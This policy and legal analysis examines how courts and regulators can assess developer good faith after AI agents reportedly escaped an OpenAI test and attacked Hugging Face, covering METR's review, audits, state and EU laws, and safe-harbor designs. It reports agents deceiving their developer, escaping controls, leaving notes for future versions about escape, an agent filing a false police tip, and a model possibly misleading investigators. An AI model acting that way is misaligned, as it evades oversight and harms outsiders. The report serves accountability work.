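On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these. The second method was better because it left OpenAI less room to choose which transcripts they saw. The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts in all and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request more data but couldn't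 search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in slightly different conditions.

Many transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators checked what they could, but couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A rival developer's model might have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

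OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for the general scope and terms of the review. It limited the published version to thirty word-for-word quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and it stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

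### Was the review independent?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The credits are a minor concern because they went into the investigation. METR also admitted that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. That is a stronger reason for caution, although METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

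In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that would probably force an accountant to withdraw from an audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

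Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but the same points apply to the OpenAI review. The lack of authority seems the most serious, because METR could investigate only what OpenAI allowed. Social ties are hard to avoid when so few people can do this work, and METR did publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI. A court should give the review considerable weight on what the agents did and very little on whether OpenAI's managers acted in good faith.

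### More access, less to publish

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

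They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight", and it relied on that one document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after the company commented. In May, METR (2026) had gone further by publishing both its original and updated reviews of an earlier risk report, with an appendix on the differences. This is good practice because readers can see what changed after the company responded.

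In October Anthropic loosened its terms, giving six METR employees workspace and access similar to that of its own staff. The company can't veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to study it and publish reasoned conclusions.

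METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

So METR saw much more than it had for the earlier review, but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic doesn't seem to have used redaction to hide bad news. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Still, a judge can't weigh blacked-out evidence, so evaluators should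 be free to give an unredacted copy to a regulator or, under seal, to a court.

### What a state can demand

All these reviews needed the developer's consent, but state attorneys general can investigate without it. In early August, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications. They also called on OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the records to be preserved included any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's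 controls.

A letter like this makes it almost impossible for a company to argue later that it didn't foresee a lawsuit, even though it isn't a court order. But it may arrive too late. If a developer deletes its transcripts after 30 days, those from June 27 would have been gone by July 27, about a week before the letter. Developers should suspend routine deletion as soon as a serious alert comes in.

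California, which did not sign the letter, sent OpenAI subpoenas for evidence. The state's Attorney General later filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says the company produced only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing selected incidents.

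In its public response to the lawsuit, OpenAI pointed to the reports it had published. These reports are valuable, but OpenAI decided what went into its own and could redact METR's. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to hold back some documents, such as legal privilege, and the complaint is only one side's account. If the allegation is right, though, it weakens the case for OpenAI's good faith, because OpenAI would have been candid in August only about what it had chosen to disclose.

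### Audits with different levels of assurance

Regular audits could find problems before anyone needs a subpoena. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

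Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. A determined developer could therefore still fool a good auditor, so a court shouldn't treat a clean audit as proof of honesty.

Brundage and colleagues would have companies disclose their financial ties with auditors, and would impose cooling-off periods on people moving between the two. Standard terms would keep a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, so an audit of Larch's sandbox would expire if the supplier rewired its network. (Three of the co-authors work at METR, which might benefit from more demand for audits, though it would also face stricter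 rules.)

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. She would prefer more of the evidence to be public.

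That is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to auditing good faith. Nobody knows how to certify that Larch's model would never attack a stranger, but an auditor can check whether somebody scanned the sandbox on Thursday, who read the result and whether the live monitor was on. A developer can pass those checks and still be running a dangerous test, so the auditor's report should state that it covers only the developer's conduct.

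### Investigating after an accident

Audits cover a company's general practices, so a serious accident needs its own investigation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called for independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks these researchers need, which is much more than METR got at OpenAI.

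| What a full investigation needs | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how the behavior arose in training was out of scope |
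| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and six days was enough for that. But even a full investigation would focus mainly on why the models misbehaved. An investigation meant to help a court would also have to cover who at the company saw the warnings.

Air-accident investigation is a useful model because the companies involved don't have to invite the investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the flight recorders after a crash and can issue subpoenas. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts, but the Board decides what to examine and writes the report. A similar body for AI could have started its review with OpenAI's May warnings, regardless of which dates the company wanted it to cover. It could also have required OpenAI to preserve the research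 model so that investigators could run it in isolation.

The Board's purpose is to prevent the next accident, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports in lawsuits for damages, though they can generally use the investigators' separate factual reports. The same arrangement would be a good compromise for AI. Engineers could speak more freely about causes, as in Anthropic's blameless reviews, and the clinic could still use the logs, dates and names to prove its case. The main difficulty is that airliners must carry recorders that meet a legal standard, whereas a new AI board might find that the developer never logged the test.

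### People inside the company

Employees can report things that no log contains. Suppose Larch's test lead tells the engineers by phone not to record any more alerts until the test is over. The hashes will all match and the alert numbers will have no gaps, so an auditor might find nothing wrong unless one of the engineers comes forward. Harley Copp's testimony about conversations at Ford was similarly useful in the Pinto case.

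Employees may see only part of what happened, and some have a grievance, so courts and regulators should treat their reports as leads and look for documents or witnesses to support them. Specific claims are much easier to check than general warnings. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on "a meaningful risk" that fast progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control. That may be right, but a court can learn very little from it about the July 7 restart. The court would learn far more from an employee who could identify who approved the restart and which warnings that person had read.

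The fifteen attorneys general were therefore right to ask for protection from retaliation as well as for documents. A developer can help by letting staff report concerns to an outside evaluator, not only to their managers. METR's team at Anthropic would be an obvious choice if its terms let it receive these reports confidentially and pass them to a regulator without the company's permission.

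## What do AI laws and bills give a developer who acted in good faith?

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most capable models from punishing safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have copied most of it. In all three states, good faith excuses little more than an honest and reasonable mistake in a public statement. Several bills would protect developers from lawsuits, while others would make them easier to sue.

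### Five laws

SB 53 is formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois law's penalties. The EU's AI Act applies to many of the same companies. Texas's law is different and mostly bans particular harmful uses of AI.

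| Law | Duties begin | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine per violation | What good faith earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | $1 million | An excuse for a false statement that was also reasonable |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as California |
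| Illinois's Safety Measures Act | January 2027; safety plans and audits in 2028 | Same as New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine without intent or negligence |
| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | January 2026 | None | $200,000, if the company can't cure the violation | A defense if the company found the violation by testing |

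### What the state laws make a developer record

The main duties in the three state laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. Suppose Larch is one of them. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it measures dangerous abilities and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The laws therefore cover models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

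AI laws and bills cover little of what happens in a particular test. Larch has to send a summary, but no state expressly requires it to keep the sandbox scan, the alert log or the reasons for a restart. If Larch blacks out part of a document it publishes, it must keep the full version for five years. It could meet all these requirements without recording anything about alert 17.

New York nearly required more. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, to have reasonable safeguards, and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) praised the last two requirements as a way to hold careless companies to account. The 2026 amendment replaced all three with California's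 approach. New York's regulator may still add reporting requirements by rule, so it could restore some of what the legislature removed.

The duty to report incidents has a bigger gap. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The dental clinic's lost bookings wouldn't count, and the theft of Hugging Face's data probably wouldn't either.

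The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. All three states exclude deception during a test designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report every test that elicited deception, and might run fewer of them. OpenAI's July evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exception would be hard to apply to agents that deceived the company during it. But for the deception to be reportable, somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide that it showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and on June 27 the on-call staff didn't even see a need to stop the run.

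So the warnings that would have been most useful to a regulator before July 11 were probably optional. The federal government has since asked for more. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's internal agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to immediately disclose any known incidents of this kind. Anthropic seems to have discovered these incidents months after they happened, while searching old logs. If it hadn't searched, the order would not have required it to disclose them, because the order covers only known incidents.

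### An excuse for honest mistakes

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

Suppose Larch's framework promises an independent check of the sandbox before every dangerous test, and Larch publicly says it is keeping that promise. The exception should apply if the outside checker forged a report and nobody at Larch had reason to suspect it. It shouldn't apply if Larch's spokesperson sincerely assumed the checks were happening and never asked. A dated file of the checks would help Larch with both parts of the exception.

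The exception was a late addition to the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among amendments that narrowed SB 53, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The law's good-faith exception covers only a company's statements. A developer that fails to follow its framework is liable for a penalty even if it acted in good faith, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little. If Larch writes "we monitor every test live" in its framework and someone forgets to switch the monitor on, Larch has broken the law, but it probably hasn't if it wrote only "we monitor tests where appropriate". Most published frameworks were already vague before any state could fine a company for breaking one.

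California could reduce this problem by requiring more detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists how detailed frameworks must be among the decisions the state still has to make in carrying out SB 53. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and governments check their claims. On that view, leniency toward honest errors is fair in the first years, but the state will learn little from vague promises, even if companies keep all of them.

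Obeying these laws doesn't stop people harmed by a developer from suing it. New York's RAISE Act preserves every duty and remedy under other laws, so the clinic could still sue Larch for negligence. It could not sue for a breach of the act itself, which gives private parties no right to sue. California's Attorney General likewise relied on two older laws when he sued OpenAI in November. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million, but he is also seeking a court order and restitution.

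### Illinois adds an auditor

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers. From 2028, an auditor with access to the unredacted documents must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company may pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

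An audit is considerably better than asking a company whether it kept its own promises. An auditor could discover that the live monitor was off, that nobody approved the change, and that the person nominally in charge had no power to stop the test. But the auditor checks Larch against Larch's own framework, so if the framework is vague, the audit won't reveal much.

The law is also written mainly for models that are released. Larch must keep the full audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", and deployment means making the model available to outsiders. It is unclear how long Larch must keep a report about a model it never releases, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

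### Europe and Texas

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, document those tests and report serious incidents. Signatories to the Act's code of practice also commit to keeping their documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. These are the strongest record-keeping duties among the five laws.

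The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models may not apply to a research model, because the Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI might be able to rely on this exclusion for the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Even for a released model, the duty to report is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it depends on how regulators read one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public software library, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this uncertainty may be part of the reason, and recommends a broader reading of the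 definition and stronger incentives for voluntary reporting. A company that stays silent because the law is unclear may be acting in good faith, but regulators learn no more from it than from a company that is hiding something.

The European Commission may fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a developer must have taken proper care, not just been sincere, to have a defense. The Commission also said in 2025 that, for the first year, it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. That year ended on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The policy was a reasonable way to persuade companies to sign, but signing a code is very weak evidence that a developer ran a particular test in good faith.

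The Texas law is the only one of the five that expressly rewards red-teaming. It bans developing or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as inciting people to hurt themselves or discriminating unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, feedback from others, or an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework such as NIST's. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing.

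A legislature could adapt the Texas defense for escaped models, because it removes one reason developers might avoid looking for problems. But the defense depends on how the company found the problem, and what the company did next is usually better evidence of good faith. Larch's engineer found the unknown server by testing, for example, but Larch then left the connection open. The defense wouldn't help Larch anyway, because the clinic's loss was not among the harms Texas bans and the law doesn't restrict ordinary negligence claims.

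### Bills that trade protection for disclosure

Some legislators would offer developers a larger reward. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil claims when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional makes a mistake while using an AI product. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that shape its behavior, and keep both up to date. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

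This exchange makes some sense because a professional can read the disclosures and decide whether to trust the product. The same reasoning justifies the safe harbor for financial forecasts. In both cases, the reasoning doesn't carry over to a model that escapes from a test, because no professional decides whether to trust Larch's agents before they reach the clinic's server.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a separate bill from the law that Illinois passed, comes closer to protecting risky testing. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published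 a report on its safety assessments at release.

Oddly, the bill could have protected Larch from liability for a disaster but not for a small accident. Larch would have had to pay if a negligent test wiped out one clinic's bookings, because the loss would be too small for the bill's protection to apply. But it might have owed nothing if the same carelessness shut down hospitals across the country and 100 people died.

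The conditions are also poorly suited to testing. Developers must publish by the model's release date, but a model still in the laboratory has none, so a court would have to decide whether an escape from a test qualifies for protection. The bill doesn't specify who must prove recklessness, or require the developer to hand over the records that might reveal it. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. A court would learn more from either step than from a published protocol, but still very little about what staff knew at the time of a test.

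Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill, which OpenAI supported, set a "very low" bar, had no means of enforcing the safety plans, and was unlikely to pass. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. Illinois enacted the audit law instead, and OpenAI supported that approach too. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed the three states' laws as the basis for a national standard.

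Other proposals would make protection depend on private auditors. California's SB 813, which stalled in committee in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. An early version would have given certified developers a defense against claims for injury and property damage. Private bodies might update their standards faster than a legislature can, and they could hire people a government can't afford.

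The weakness is that developers would choose and pay the body whose certificate protects them in court. A strict certifier would lose customers unless the state quickly revoked the licenses of lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues thought auditors can't yet rule out deception by the companies they audit. A certificate is therefore useful evidence of a developer's general practices, but a bad reason to dismiss the clinic's claim before anyone has looked at the log for the weekend in question.

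### Bills that make developers easier to sue

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill with no force until a state adopts it, takes nearly the opposite approach. It would treat the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider the quality and independence of the developer's testing, and whether the developer kept records of its methods, results and any decision to release the model despite known risks. Complying with regulations or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim.

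The bill would require developers to keep contemporaneous records, including logs, red-team results and records of who could shut the model down, for six years after deployment or release. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could infer that the records would have hurt the developer's case. This is much tougher than the federal rule on lost electronic records, which requires proof of intent, and it would also apply to a developer that never made any records. The inference is fair because the bill specifies in advance what developers must keep.

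Good testing records would still help an honest developer as evidence that its model wasn't defective. But this bill, too, is mainly about released products. If a developer never releases a model, the six-year period has no clear starting point, and a court might doubt that an internal research model is a product in the ordinary sense. A legislature that wanted to cover risky testing should start the period on the day of the test.

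Congress has moved in the same direction since the summer's attacks. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Around the end of that month, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat then proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers.

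As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is law. A federal duty of care might change little for the clinic, which can already sue for negligence. Overriding the state laws could matter a lot, because if Congress didn't replace their reporting and audit duties, developers would have fewer records to produce in a negligence case. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes an earlier bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and stopped states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years.

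The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to make AI safer, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), so a general liability waiver for developers looks unlikely for now. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. Relying on lawsuits will work badly if victims can't tell whom to sue or what they have to prove.

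### Would a safe harbor make testing safer?

Supporters of safe harbors rightly point out that a developer testing for dangerous abilities bears the legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to the public. If the developer keeps honest records, claimants can use them against it. A legislature could therefore encourage testing and record-keeping by protecting developers who do both.

However, a developer that took reasonable care already has a defense to negligence. A safe harbor adds certainty. Larch no longer has to worry that a jury, knowing the clinic lost its bookings, will decide the danger was obvious all along. That certainty is useful to a careful company, but much more valuable to a careless one that can easily meet the safe harbor's conditions.

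In the earlier example of live monitoring, the chance of an escape is 2 percent. Monitoring that stops half of all escapes costs Larch $2 million and saves outsiders an expected $5 million, so ordinary negligence law gives Larch a good reason to buy it. If a statute instead protected any developer that publishes a safety plan, Larch could publish one, skip the monitoring and save $2 million, while outsiders' expected losses would be $5 million higher.

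If the statute had made live monitoring a condition of protection, Larch would probably have bought it. Safe harbors can therefore improve safety if legislators choose the right conditions and keep them current. That is difficult in AI because a sandbox that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for the next.

### Evidence from employment law

Employment law gives some idea of how organizations respond when courts reward visible procedures. After American law banned discrimination at work, employers adopted written policies, grievance procedures and training. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called many of these measures "symbolic structures" because they showed attention to the law whether or not they changed how managers behaved. In a 2011 analysis of more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges had increasingly treated the existence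 of such structures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked.

Another study suggests that the type of structure matters. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which programs preceded gains for women and Black Americans in management. Diversity training had little effect. Employers did better when they made a specific person or committee responsible for results.

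The critics had good reason to predict that companies would produce paperwork, although findings about hiring managers may not apply to AI models and neither study tested a safe harbor for dangerous experiments. SB 3444 would have rewarded a published protocol, which a company can write without changing anything it does. A statute that required developers to show who had authority to stop the test, and whether that person had ever used it, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

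### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Since November 2018, Ohio has had a safe harbor for a closely related problem, data breaches. A business that suffers a breach has an affirmative defense to tort claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures. It must show that it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's, and that it was complying with the program. Whether a program is adequate depends on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data, among other things.

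The Ohio law is better than SB 3444 in two respects. Outside experts write and revise the frameworks, so a business can't set its own standard. The business must also prove that it did what its program required, so a hospital that wrote an excellent policy but never installed the updates should lose.

There is little evidence on whether the law has made Ohio's businesses more secure. Companies that adopt a good program might have done so anyway, and a fall in reported breaches could mean only that businesses detected fewer. The disadvantage for victims is clearer. If the defense succeeds, someone whose medical records were stolen gets nothing from a tort claim, even if a jury would have found the hospital careless in a way the framework didn't cover.

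The Ohio approach would also be hard to copy for AI testing currently. Security frameworks draw on decades of attacks against thousands of companies, but no comparable standard exists for containing a model that can find new flaws in its own sandbox.

### What aviation offers in return for candor

Aviation has had more success with a narrower kind of protection. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending toward Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

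In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who reports a violation within ten days will normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still find that the violation occurred. The protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, and it doesn't affect passengers' claims for compensation. NASA removes names before sharing what it has learned.

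NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes in exchange for fairly modest protection. That total doesn't prove that the reports prevented crashes, because flying has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft and training.

AI regulators could use the same bargain for near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May, before anyone outside was known to have been harmed. Suppose OpenAI could have avoided a fine for any related breach of its safety framework by reporting this within ten days. With a report, a regulator would have known by early June, and other developers could have checked their own package services. If OpenAI hadn't reported it, the company would have had no protection later.

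Confidentiality would be much harder to preserve than in aviation, because only a handful of companies could have lost control of hundreds of agents, whereas thousands of pilots might have misread an approach. A regulator might have to publish the technical lesson without the date or scale of the incident. Reports would also usually come from a company's lawyers rather than a worried pilot, so they would probably reveal less.

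The federal government may be moving in this direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company Emergent's news page, reports that a White House group has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. This is a sensible offer if it covers only penalties from regulators, as that description suggests. The clinic would keep its claim, and the regulator would give up a fine it might never have collected without the report.

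### Lower penalties, with compensation still owed

A legislature can reward good faith and still let victims recover their losses, as Connecticut's cybersecurity law does. A business there that follows a recognized security framework is protected from punitive damages after a data breach, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. In the monitoring example, a similar rule would give Larch credit for its preparations and still leave it a reason to spend $2 million to avoid causing $5 million of harm.

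This seems the best starting point for risky testing. The protection would cover fines and punitive damages, which are meant partly to punish, but not ordinary compensation. It would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a developer could ignore a warning and still be protected by filing the right forms.

Developers would get more help from a rebuttable presumption that any developer who met the statute's conditions took reasonable care. The clinic might rebut it with a scan result that nobody acted on. But Larch holds the scan, the log and the names of everyone who read them, so in practice the presumption could easily give Larch complete protection.

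A legislature could prevent that by making the presumption depend on disclosure. Larch would have to give the clinic its risk record, test plan and alert log at the start of the case, under a confidentiality order if necessary. It would lose the presumption on any matter where it withheld a record or failed to make one the law required. It should also lose the presumption entirely once the clinic proves that someone with the power to stop the test received a warning that went unanswered. Larch could still argue that it acted reasonably, but it would have to persuade the court with evidence.
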